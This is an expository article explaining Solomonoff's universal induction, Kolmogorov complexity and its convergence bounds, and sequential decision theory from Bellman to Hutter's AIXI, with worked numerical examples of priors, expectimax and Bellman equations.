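# Universal induction for predicting unknown sequences and decision theory for acting in known environments

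## Two problems: predicting what comes next and choosing what to do

Universal induction and sequential decision theory are mathematical theories of reasoning under uncertainty. Universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff founded in the early 1960s, predicts how a sequence will continue when the process that generates it is unknown. Sequential decision theory grew out of work by John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Richard Bellman in the 1940s and 1950s. It finds the best course of action when choices affect what happens later and the relevant probabilities are known. Since 2000, Marcus Hutter and others have tried to combine the two into a single theory of an agent that acts well in an unknown environment.

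A weather forecaster has to predict, and his forecasts do not affect the weather. If he announces sunshine and it rains, he has made an error, but the next morning he has the same weather records as a colleague who got it right. A chess player has to choose moves, and each move changes the positions she will face. If she loses a piece through a blunder on move ten, she plays the rest of the game without it and never sees the positions that a better move would have led to. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls the forecaster's kind of setting passive and the chess player's active. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella is passive because it does not change the weather, and the same is roughly true of a small share purchase, which hardly moves the market. Treating a patient is active, since the patient may die of the wrong treatment. Hutter considers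 the analysis of active settings "immensely more involved".

The passive–active distinction is independent of how much the forecaster or player knows about the source of their observations. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

| | Probabilities known | Probabilities unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs do not affect the sequence | Predicting from a known distribution (betting on a coin of known bias) | Solomonoff's universal induction (continuing 1, 4, 9, 16, …) |
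| Outputs affect the sequence | Sequential decision theory (playing against an opponent whose habits one knows exactly) | Acting in an unknown environment (treating a patient with an untested drug) |

The top left cell, prediction with known probabilities, is trivial in principle. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 learns nothing useful by watching it. She can choose the bet with the smallest expected loss, and no other rule does better on average. In the cell to its right, the forecaster must learn the probabilities from the sequence itself. Solomonoff's method does this for any source with a computable probability distribution, and its forecasts approach the true probabilities as the data accumulate.

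In the bottom left cell there is again nothing to learn, but each choice must take all later choices into account. Leike (2016) calls this planning in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, and says that the best behaviour is mathematically clear but hard to find with limited computation. He considers the bottom right cell fundamentally harder. There the agent must learn how its environment works while living with the consequences of its experiments, and what it learns depends on what it tries.

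In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter (2001) describes decision theory as "suited for active agents in known environments" and Solomonoff's theory as suited for "passive prediction of unknown environments". Since each theory supplies what the other lacks, the hope is that together they cover active agents in unknown environments.

### What it means to know the environment

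In this literature, knowing an environment means knowing its probabilities, though the outcomes can still be uncertain. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) gives an example. A man owns two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one machine. Each time he uses the machine in Anaconda, it extracts a fixed fraction of the remaining gold with probability p, and otherwise it extracts nothing and breaks beyond repair. Bonanza works the same way, with its own probability and fraction. The owner knows these figures and the amount of gold in each mine, but not whether the machine will survive its next use. As long as the machine works, he must choose which mine to use it in next to maximize the expected total amount of gold extracted.

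*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins with an agent that knows the exact program by which its environment runs, so chance plays no part. If there are finitely many possible actions, observations and time steps, the agent can evaluate every possible way of behaving in advance and choose the best. Hutter remarks that this unrealistic assumption has "trivialized everything", and he then replaces the program with a probability distribution, μ. Either the environment really is random, or it follows fixed rules and μ expresses the agent's uncertainty about which rules they are.

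Under the second reading, the two columns of the table still differ in their standard of success, although an agent in an unknown environment can also assign probabilities to the various possibilities. In the left column, μ is correct by assumption, and the best action is the one with the best average result under μ. In the right column, the agent chooses by its own beliefs, but the results follow the true probabilities, which may be quite different. A theorem is needed to establish how well such an agent does under the true probabilities.

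Bellman saw this problem early. *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, which he and Kalaba revised in February 1959, ranks control problems by what the controller knows. Deterministic problems are level zero, problems involving chance with known probabilities are level one, and those with fixed but unknown probabilities are level two. In their example, a system receives a random push of 1 or 0 at every stage while a controller tries to hold it near a target. At level one, the controller knows the probability of a push. At level two, it has only an initial estimate of how likely each value of that probability is, and it revises the estimate as pushes arrive.

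The problem in the bottom right cell thus predates Hutter's work on it by four decades. Bellman and Kalaba could write down general equations for it, but these involved functions of functions, which made them impossible to calculate with. They therefore assumed that the controller knows the form of the distribution and lacks only the values of a few parameters. In the example of the pushes, the controller then needs to remember only how many past pushes were 1s and how many were 0s.

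### The vocabulary of prediction

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin without revealing which one it is and tosses it repeatedly, and an onlooker writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

A probability distribution over sequences gives each finite string the probability that the sequence begins with it. The probability of a string must equal the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions. For a fair coin, 101 has probability 1/8, and 1010 and 1011 each have probability 1/16. The conditional probability of the next symbol, given the symbols already seen, is the probability of the extended string divided by the probability of the string so far. The probability that a fair coin gives another 1 after 101 is therefore 1/16 divided by 1/8, or 1/2.

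A prior is the weight a hypothesis has before the data come in, and a posterior is its weight afterwards. Suppose each coin has a prior of 1/2 and the first three tosses are heads. The probability of this is 1/8 with the fair coin and 1 with the two-headed coin. Multiplying by the priors and rescaling so that the weights add up to 1 gives posteriors of 1/9 for the fair coin and 8/9 for the two-headed coin. The onlooker's forecast for a fourth head is the weighted average of the two coins' forecasts, 1/9 × 1/2 + 8/9 × 1 = 17/18. One tail would permanently reduce the two-headed coin's weight to zero. Leike notes that a hypothesis that starts at zero also stays there whatever the evidence, even if it is true. A learner must therefore start with some weight on everything that might happen.

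Solomonoff's theory applies this arithmetic to a far larger set of hypotheses, containing every one that a computer could use to generate a sequence. Defining that set requires a standard computer. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. One Turing machine might turn every 0 of its input into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. A universal Turing machine can imitate all the others. Given a program that describes the bit-flipping machine, together with the input 0110, it prints 1001.

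The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print the string and stop. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program with a loop prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses usually has a K of around a million, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself. Switching to another universal machine changes K by no more than a constant that is the same for all strings, though that constant can dominate the value of K for short strings. No program can compute K for every string. The complexity of a hypothesis is the length of the shortest program that specifies it, and the universal mixture ξ gives a hypothesis of complexity K a prior weight of about 2⁻ᴷ.

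Unlike a coin, a program used as a hypothesis may stop producing output. Suppose a program prints a 1 and then, with probability 1/4, enters an endless silent loop; otherwise it continues with fair random bits. The string 1 has probability 1, but 10 and 11 have probability only 3/8 each, and the remaining 1/4 is the probability that nothing follows the 1. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that allows such a shortfall. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recall that Solomonoff was bothered by predicting with anything less than a full probability distribution. He had a long technical argument with the mathematicians Leonid Levin and Robert Solovay, in which he favoured rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

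### The vocabulary of action

A loss is the penalty for giving a certain output when a certain symbol follows. Suppose the loss is 0.2 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day, 1 for being caught in the rain without one, and 0 otherwise. If rain has probability p, the expected loss is 0.2 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and p without it, so taking it is better whenever p is above 1/6. The person deciding does act and bear the consequences, but she still belongs in the top row of the table because her choice doesn't affect the weather. She can therefore make each day's decision without considering later days.

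In the bottom row, agent and environment take turns. In cycle t, the agent outputs an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to accumulate reward. For the chess player, the observation is the position after her opponent's reply, and the reward might be 0 throughout the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, so before her third move it is a₁e₁a₂e₂. The environment μ gives the probability of each possible percept, given the history and the latest action. In a passive environment, the actions do not affect these probabilities.

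Rewards are losses with the sign reversed, but the forecaster in the prediction problem knows the table of losses in advance, while an agent may not know what earns a reward until it receives one. Hutter's two-page paper handles this by treating the loss or reward as part of the percept, so uncertainty about the goal becomes part of the uncertainty about μ.

A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. For a gambler at a slot machine with two levers, "pull the same lever again if it has just paid, otherwise change" is a policy. A fixed list of actions is also a policy, but usually a poor one. Bellman and Kalaba stress that choosing all decisions at the start is equivalent to choosing them stage by stage when nothing is left to chance, but that with chance the equivalence holds only in special cases. For example, a driver loses nothing by choosing every turn before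 leaving home if the roads are always open, but if floods may close some of them, she does better to decide at the junctions.

### How the two theories met

Decision theory is older than universal induction. Hutter traces it to von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose book on the theory of games appeared in 1944, and to Bellman, who developed its standard method in the 1950s. *Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1957) develops the Bellman equations, which reduce a long chain of decisions to one decision at a time.

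Solomonoff started from a different question, which was how to continue a sequence given its opening. In 1956 he attended the summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to Gács and Vitányi, the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested there that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input from which a given machine computes a desired output. Solomonoff replied that continuing a sequence was not a problem of that form. McCarthy wondered whether we wouldn't accept a machine's continuation if we had seen it produce the opening, and the discussion went no further. Solomonoff's eventual answer was similar to McCarthy's idea but used all possible machines instead of one.

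Solomonoff outlined universal induction in a 1960 report, where he assigned probability 2⁻ⁿ to a sequence whose shortest binary description has n digits. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, then set out four models of induction and admitted that few of the results were rigorous. The theorem that justifies the method, which shows that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities, came only in 1978. Meanwhile, the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had independently arrived at the same measure of complexity while working on problems of information and randomness. Solomonoff's papers attracted little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968.

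The two lines of work had little to do with each other until December 2000, when Hutter (2000) combined them in the technical report *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. He started with the decision-maker who knows μ and replaced μ with the universal mixture ξ, extended to account for actions, which gave the agent AIXI. In the two-page summary of the following year, Hutter conjectured that no other agent could learn or solve problems significantly faster. By 2009 he was more cautious, writing that the convergence results were much weaker than those for passive prediction and that "victory cannot be claimed yet". The textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) nevertheless describes AIXI as the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour, a status that Leike had disputed in 2016.

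## How universal induction predicts an unknown sequence

Solomonoff's method assigns a probability to every string before any data arrive, then uses these probabilities to predict how a sequence continues. This assignment, called the universal prior, can be defined either as a sum over programs or as an average over hypotheses.

### A computer fed with coin tosses

Take a universal Turing machine that reads its input from left to right and never erases a symbol it has printed. Toss a fair coin to get each bit of the input. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x. Written as a sum, it is

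M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal here if the machine has to read all of it to finish printing x. Suppose the machine prints 1s forever after reading 01. The coin produces 01 first with probability 1/4, so this program adds 1/4 to M(111). The inputs 010 and 011 also lead to 111, but the 1/4 already includes their probability. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, points out that minimal does not mean shortest. A string x can have many minimal programs, some of them very long, and all of them add to M(x).

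The sum cannot exceed 1 because no minimal program for x is the beginning of another. Bédard (2025) proves this bound, called Kraft's inequality, in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* by matching each program p with the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits start with p's bits. These numbers fill an interval of length 2^(−length of p). The intervals do not overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1.

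Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so short programs dominate the sum. Suppose a 500-bit program prints the binary digits of π. M then assigns the first million digits a probability of at least 2^(−500), while a fair coin would produce them with probability 2^(−1,000,000). The conditional probability that y follows x is M(xy)/M(x). M's values depend on the choice of universal machine, and no program can compute them exactly.

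### A weighted average of hypotheses

The other definition is the universal mixture, which extends the arithmetic of the two coins in the bag to a large class of hypotheses ν:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

In 1964 Solomonoff considered the class of all computable probability distributions. No program can list them, because no program can determine in general which candidates define a distribution and which run forever without producing a value. Levin therefore widened the class to all lower-semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure is lower-semicomputable if a program can compute ever better estimates of its values from below, even if nobody can tell how close the estimates are. A program can list all of these, and ξ is one of them.

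The two definitions agree because every lower-semicomputable semimeasure ν describes the output of some machine fed with coin tosses. A universal machine can imitate that machine after reading a d-bit description of it. The coin tosses produce this description with probability 2^(−d), and the bits that follow serve as the imitated machine's input. The description therefore contributes 2^(−d) · ν(x) to M(x), and adding up the contributions of all machines gives a weighted average. A fair coin, for example, corresponds to the machine that copies its input to its output. M therefore covers random sources even though it is defined using only deterministic programs.

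Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, states that the two definitions of the universal prior agree up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved the stronger result that the two definitions produce exactly the same class of priors if one may use any universal machine and the other any suitable weights.

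Hutter sees three older ideas in universal induction. Occam's razor is the advice to choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Epicurus is credited with the seemingly opposite advice to keep every hypothesis that fits. The universal prior gives every hypothesis in the class a positive weight, following Epicurus, and makes that weight smaller as K grows, following Occam. Bayes' rule, the third idea, then updates the weights as data arrive, as it did with the two coins.

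Infinitely many hypotheses cannot all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Under any prior, all but finitely many hypotheses must have a weight below one in a million, and the universal prior gives these low weights to the complex hypotheses.

### Three hypotheses and a run of 1s

An example with three hypotheses is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, "always 1" has a weight of 1/4, "1010…" has a weight of 1/4, a fair coin has a weight of 1/2, and the data turn out to be all 1s.

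| Data so far | Weight of "always 1" | Weight of "1010…" | Weight of fair coin | Chance of a 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 111 | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 9/10 |

The chance of a 1 drops from 3/4 to 1/2 after the first 1. Both patterns predicted that symbol and gained weight, but they predict different symbols next. The second 1 rules out the alternating pattern, leaving only "always 1" and the coin. The coin loses about half its remaining weight with every further 1. After n 1s in a row (n at least 2), the chance of a 0 is 1/(2ⁿ + 2), which is below one in a thousand by n = 10.

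A common way to score such forecasts is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the symbol that occurred. The loss is 0 if the forecast gave that symbol probability 1, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it gave probability 1/2. The losses on the first five 1s are 0.29, 0.69, 0.18, 0.11 and 0.06. On an endless run of 1s, the total loss is exactly ln 4, or about 1.39.

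Adding the logarithms of the forecasts gives the logarithm of their product, and that product is the mixture's probability for the whole string. For n 1s, this probability is 1/4 from "always 1" plus an amount from the coin that shrinks as n grows. It approaches 1/4, so the total loss approaches minus the logarithm of 1/4, or ln 4, which is determined entirely by the initial weight of the true hypothesis.

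If the data had been an endless run of 0s, the first symbol would have eliminated both patterns. The mixture would then have forecast 1/2 and lost another 0.69 at every step. Solomonoff's class avoids this because it contains "always 0" and every other pattern that a program can print.

### Why the forecasts converge

The same reasoning works for random sources and for the universal class. Let μ be the true distribution, which can be any computable distribution, and let w be its weight in ξ. Hutter gives the argument for any finite alphabet in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*.

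It starts from dominance. Since ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and w · μ(x) is one of them,

ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x) for every string x.

Dividing and taking logarithms gives

ln [μ(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ ln (1/w).

With the universal weight w = 2^(−K(μ)), the right-hand side equals K(μ) · ln 2. It does not depend on how long x is.

By the chain rule, the probability of a string is the product of the conditional probabilities of its symbols. The logarithm on the left is therefore a sum with one term per symbol:

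Σₜ ln [μ(xₜ | past)/ξ(xₜ | past)] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

Each term is the log loss of ξ on that symbol minus the log loss of μ. A forecaster using ξ therefore loses at most K(μ) · ln 2 more than one using μ, however long the sequence is. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) states this bound in bits: the excess loss over any machine's forecasts is at most the length of the program that makes the universal machine imitate that machine.

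The argument so far does not assume that μ is the true source. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) treats the inequality as a guarantee in its own right, because it holds for every sequence and every forecaster in the class. If any of these forecasters predicts the data well, the mixture predicts it nearly as well.

To get from losses to probabilities, one does have to assume that μ generates the data. On a single sequence, ξ can beat μ at some steps by luck, so some of the terms can be negative. Averaged over what μ might produce next, each term becomes a relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is never negative. The relative entropy is also at least as large as the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities added together. If the true chance of a 1 is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.6, for example, the relative entropy is 0.0204 and the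 squared differences for 0 and 1 add up to 0.02. Hence

Σₜ E[squared error of the forecast at step t] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2,

where E stands for the average over sequences drawn from μ. The sum runs over infinitely many steps and is still finite, so the errors must shrink to zero, with probability 1. This is Solomonoff's convergence theorem.

If μ takes 100 bits to describe, the total squared error is at most 69.3. In a binary sequence, if the forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to 1, each accounts for half of this error. On average, the forecast for a 1 is therefore off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 3,470 of the infinitely many steps. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) extends the theorem to alphabets with infinitely many symbols.

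Sterkenburg doubts that Occam's razor contributes to this result. The proof relies on dominance, which any prior has if it gives every hypothesis positive weight. He is right about convergence. The preference for simplicity affects only the size of the bound, which is small for simple sources and large for complex ones. Hutter argues that no other reasonable choice of weights would do much better. If a short program can compute the other weights, their bound can be lower than K(μ) · ln 2 by at most a constant.

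### When the remaining errors come

The theorem limits the total error but does not fix when the errors occur. Hutter shows that after n 1s in a row, M assigns a 0 a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n this is less than 1/n, but it jumps up whenever n has a short description. If each 1 stands for a sunrise, M assigns a higher probability to a break after 2²⁰ sunrises than after a nearby number with no pattern, because "print 2²⁰ 1s and then a 0" is a short program that is still consistent with an unbroken run of 2²⁰ 1s. Hutter concedes that this looks odd, but he recalls that programmers did expect trouble on 1 January 2000. The jumps must become rare or small as n grows, because the probabilities of a 0 add up to a finite total over all n.

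Once some data have been seen, the bound on total errors can be a poor guide to how many errors remain. Hutter gives the example of a sequence that repeats one picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound for the whole sequence then allows roughly a million errors. But anyone who has seen the picture a couple of times expects it again, and so does a forecaster using M. Hutter gives a second bound for this case, in which the number of remaining errors depends on how many bits it takes to describe μ given the data seen so far, which is a small number after the first picture.

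Convergence with probability 1 also allows exceptions, provided that together they have probability zero. These exceptions can include sequences that are Martin-Löf random for μ, meaning that they pass every effective statistical test of having come from μ. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (2007) constructs such sequences on which the forecasts fail to converge for certain choices of the universal prior.

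### The next symbol and the whole future

Next-symbol forecasts can converge without settling questions about the distant future, such as whether a 0 will ever appear. Laplace's rule of succession illustrates this. Laplace treated each sunrise as the toss of a coin with unknown bias, and assumed every bias between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. After n sunrises in a row, the chance of another is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). Hutter recounts that Laplace assumed 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and put the chance of no sunrise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

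Suppose the sun rises every day forever. Laplace's forecasts for the next day then converge to the truth. But after n sunrises, his rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) that the sun rises on every one of the next k days. With n = 1,826,213, this probability is exactly 1/2 for the next 1,826,214 days, and it approaches zero as k grows. No number of sunrises gives "the sun will always rise" a probability above zero, because Laplace's prior assigns probability zero to any single exact bias.

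In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins studied when two distributions come to agree about the whole future of a sequence. One distribution merges with another if the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event, given the data so far, shrinks to zero. These events can depend on the entire infinite future, such as "no 0 ever appears" or "1s outnumber 0s in the long run". Blackwell and Dubins proved that ξ merges with μ, with μ-probability 1, whenever ξ gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that this condition, called absolute continuity, is essentially necessary too. Laplace's rule violates it when the true sequence is certain to be all 1s, because the rule gives that sequence probability 0.

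Dominance guarantees the condition, because if ξ gives every string at least w times its true probability, it does the same for every event. Leike concludes that M merges with every computable distribution. This takes some extra care because M is only a semimeasure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for any countable class of semimeasures.

For a deterministic sequence, Hutter proves in two lines that the probability ξ gives to all the symbols from step t to any later step, given those before t, approaches 1 as t grows. The probability ξ gives to the first n symbols never rises as n grows and never falls below w, so it converges to a positive number c. The conditional probability is the ratio of two such probabilities, so it approaches c/c = 1. In the three-hypothesis example, the probability that every later symbol is a 1 equals the weight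 of "always 1", which is 4/5 after three 1s and 512/513 after ten.

Merging is the stronger property, but Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not limit the total error, as Solomonoff's bound of K(μ) · ln 2 does. Next-symbol forecasts can also succeed where merging fails. Leike gives the example of a coin whose bias no program can compute. M does not merge with this coin, but its forecasts for the next toss still converge to the true bias because M dominates coins with computable biases arbitrarily close to it.

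### What the forecasts cost

Forecasts are usually used to make decisions. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.15 and the forecast is 0.20. With the umbrella losses from before, taking the umbrella is better when the chance of rain is above 1/6. The forecast therefore leads to taking it, at an expected loss of 0.17, which is 0.02 more than the expected loss from leaving it at home. If the true chance is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.3, the error is four times as large but adds nothing to the expected loss, because both probabilities are above 1/6.

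Hutter turned convergence into a bound on losses. Let the loss at each step lie between 0 and 1. The informed predictor knows μ and always makes the decision with the smallest expected loss. Call its total expected loss L. The universal predictor decides in the same way but uses ξ in place of μ. Its total expected loss exceeds L by at most

2 · ln 2 · K(μ) + 2 · √(L · ln 2 · K(μ)).

In the simplest case, the predictor guesses each symbol and has a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so its total loss is the number of errors. (The formula in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* has the 0 and 1 the wrong way round.) Even the informed predictor can make many errors, because a coin that it knows lands heads with probability 0.7 still lands tails about three times in ten.

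For a source with K(μ) = 100 bits on which the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, the first term of the bound is about 139 and the second about 1,665. The universal predictor therefore makes at most about 1,804 more errors, or 18 per cent more. By the time the informed predictor has made a million errors, the excess is at most about 16,800, which is less than 2 per cent. The excess may keep growing, but only with the square root of L. If the source is deterministic, the informed predictor makes no errors, so the second term is zero and the universal predictor makes at most 138 errors, however long the sequence is.

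These numbers are upper limits, and the actual excess may be much smaller. But errors proportional to K(μ) are unavoidable for most sources. For example, most sequences that start with 100 arbitrary bits and continue with 0s forever take about 100 bits to describe. Averaged over all of them, any method of guessing gets 50 of the first 100 symbols wrong. Hutter found classes and weights for which the error bound is tight. He also showed that ξ is Pareto optimal, meaning that any predictor with a smaller loss in one environment has a larger loss in another.

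The bound applies to gambling if one treats lost profit as a loss. Hutter shows that if some betting scheme makes a steady average profit against a source, the universal scheme eventually becomes profitable too. The time this takes grows in proportion to K(μ) and is longer when the average profit is small.

### What the proof needs from a passive setting

The derivation of convergence does not involve decisions. It requires only that the forecaster sees every symbol, whatever he predicted, so that he can reweigh every hypothesis, including those he did not act on. Because he sees every symbol, the sum from the chain rule has a term for each one. A bank that decides on loans has less complete data, because it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

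The loss bound also depends on each error adding loss at only one step. Decisions do not affect later symbols, so the universal and the informed predictor face the same sequence even when they decide differently, and one can compare their losses symbol by symbol. A wrong guess adds at most 1 to the total loss. Hutter notes that neither predictor has to plan ahead, because its decisions do not change the rest of the sequence.

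The universal predictor also never has to explore, that is, to make a decision that looks worse in order to learn something. The next symbol appears and is equally informative whatever the guess. Someone who ignored the forecasts and guessed 0 at every step would lose more but end up with exactly the same weights on the hypotheses.

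## How decision theory finds the best actions when the environment is known

Predictors face the same sequence whatever they guess, but agents that act differently soon face different situations, so we can't compare their decisions one by one. Sequential decision theory instead compares whole policies by their expected total reward. An agent that knows the environment's probabilities can use this comparison to calculate a best action for every history.

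### Agent, environment and value

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines joined by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a private working tape. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it, so the percept eₜ can depend on the actions up to aₜ but not on later ones. Hutter calls such an environment chronological.

Let h be the history before cycle t. The environment μ gives each possible percept a probability μ(eₜ | h aₜ), and the chain rule extends this to several cycles:

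μ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = μ(e₁ | a₁) · μ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · μ(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ).

Leike warns against reading μ as a joint distribution over actions and percepts. It contains no probability that the agent will choose a₁, only the probabilities of what follows if it does. The policy π supplies the choices. Together, π and μ determine how likely every history is, and therefore the expected total reward. For an agent whose last cycle is m, the value of π after history h is

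V^π(h) = E[rₜ + … + rₘ | h],

where π chooses the actions and μ generates the percepts. AIμ is the agent that follows a policy with the highest value. If several policies tie, any of them will do.

### Planning backwards from the last cycle

An agent in a hall has two possible actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the hall. Action B gives a reward of 0 and takes the agent through a door, from which it cannot return. The door leads with equal probability to a room that gives a reward of 5 in every later cycle or a room that gives 0 in every later cycle. The agent knows all this but cannot see which room it would enter.

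It is easiest to start with the last cycle, where only the immediate reward matters and A is better. With two cycles left, the agent can add the known value of the last cycle to the reward of each action. Repeating this step gives the values for three or more cycles.

| Cycles left | A now, then the best actions | B now | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 | B |
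| 3 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 0 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 | B |
| 10 | 1 + 20 = 21 | 9 × 2.5 = 22.5 | B |

The theory ranks policies by their average result, so B counts as the best action even though half the agents that choose it end up with nothing.

Written for any environment, the step from one row to the next is

V*(h) = maxₐ Σₑ μ(e | h a) · [r(e) + V*(h a e)],

where V* is the highest achievable value, r(e) is the reward in percept e, and V* is 0 after the last cycle. Substituting the formula into itself until the last cycle gives AIμ's action directly:

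aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) · μ(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ).

Each maximum is taken over the actions in brackets and each sum over the percepts, and argmax picks the action that attains the maximum. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax because it alternates expectations and maxima. Hutter compares it to minimax, the method used by chess programs. Minimax assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply, whereas expectimax averages over the possible percepts.

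The maxima and sums must alternate in the order of events. When the agent chooses aₜ₊₁, it has seen eₜ but not eₜ₊₁, so the maximum over aₜ₊₁ must come between the sums over eₜ and eₜ₊₁. Putting all the sums first would let the agent look behind the door before choosing. With two cycles left, it would choose B whenever the good room was there, for a reward of 5, and would otherwise choose A twice, for a reward of 2. The average is 3.5, which no real policy can reach.

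Putting all the maxima first makes the opposite mistake, because the agent must then choose every action in advance. Suppose the door leads instead, with equal probability, to a red room where the left drawer holds a reward of 5 or to a blue room where the right drawer holds it. An agent that sees the colour before choosing a drawer always gets the 5, but one that must choose before entering gets 2.5 on average.

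An agent that maximised only its next reward would always choose A in the hall, however many cycles it had left. Hutter makes the same point with a series of chess games in which the only reward is 1 for each win. Until a win is one move away, every legal move has the same immediate reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer a good move to a blunder. Hutter adds that it would still play very badly if the reward also depended on the number of pieces on the board.

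This short-sightedness does no harm in prediction, because a guess does not affect later symbols. Suppose the action is a guess at the next bit of a sequence and the reward is 1 if the guess is right. Hutter shows that AIμ then guesses exactly as the informed predictor does, and that its value over m cycles is m minus the expected number of errors. The agent needs no observation besides the reward, because a wrong guess of 0 means the bit was 1. With three symbols, a wrong guess would leave two possibilities.

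### States and the Bellman equations

With 2 actions and 100 possible percepts, each cycle multiplies the number of histories by 200. Over 20 cycles, expectimax would have to examine about 10⁴⁶ histories. The two-room example avoids this because only the agent's present location matters, not how it got there.

An environment with this property is a Markov decision process, or MDP. The probabilities of the next percept depend only on the latest observation and the current action, and the observation then goes by the name of state. The Bellman equations follow from the general formula by working backwards. In the last cycle, the best expected reward depends only on the state s, because the probabilities do. If the best value with n − 1 cycles left depends only on the state, then everything on the right-hand side of the formula with n cycles left depends only on the state too. All histories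 that end in the same state therefore have the same value:

Vₙ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′, r | s, a) · [r + Vₙ₋₁(s′)], with V₀ = 0.

Here P(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r, and the sum runs over all s′ and r.

A table with one entry for each state and number of remaining cycles now replaces the tree of histories. If the reward is fixed for each transition, 100 states and 2 actions require 100 × 2 × 100 = 20,000 terms per cycle, or 400,000 for 20 cycles. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks explain in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) that the agent can choose actions using only the current state and the cycle number without reducing its expected reward.

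For tasks with no last cycle, the usual approach is to give each reward γ times the weight of the one before, with γ between 0 and 1. The number of remaining cycles then drops out:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′, r | s, a) · [r + γ · V(s′)].

The unknown V appears on both sides of the equation, and two standard ways to solve for it are value iteration and policy iteration. Value iteration starts with any guess for V, substitutes it into the right side, and uses the result as the next guess. Each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Policy iteration starts with any policy, computes its value in every state by solving a system of linear equations, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until no switch helps. With discounting, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state.

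### Whole histories as states

Many environments are not MDPs if the agent's current percept is taken as the state. For example, one frame of a video game shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Leike notes that most games for the Atari 2600 console become MDPs if the agent treats the last four frames as a single percept. The number of states is then finite but can be enormous, since the only general limit is the 256¹²⁸ possible configurations of the console's 128 bytes of memory.

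In his two-page paper, Hutter takes the entire history as the state, so AIμ does not rely on such a shortcut. The general formula for V* then has the form of a Bellman equation, with μ(e | h a) as the transition probability from history h to the longer history h a e. This works even if the environment's rules change over time, depend on the distant past or involve things the agent cannot see. Hutter later replaces μ with ξ in this general form.

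When each state is a complete history, no state ever recurs, because the history gets longer in every cycle. Two histories that differ only in their first percept count as different states, even if the difference no longer matters. The table of values is therefore as large as the tree it was supposed to replace. Hutter considers the Bellman form artificial here and prefers the explicit formula with alternating maxima and sums.

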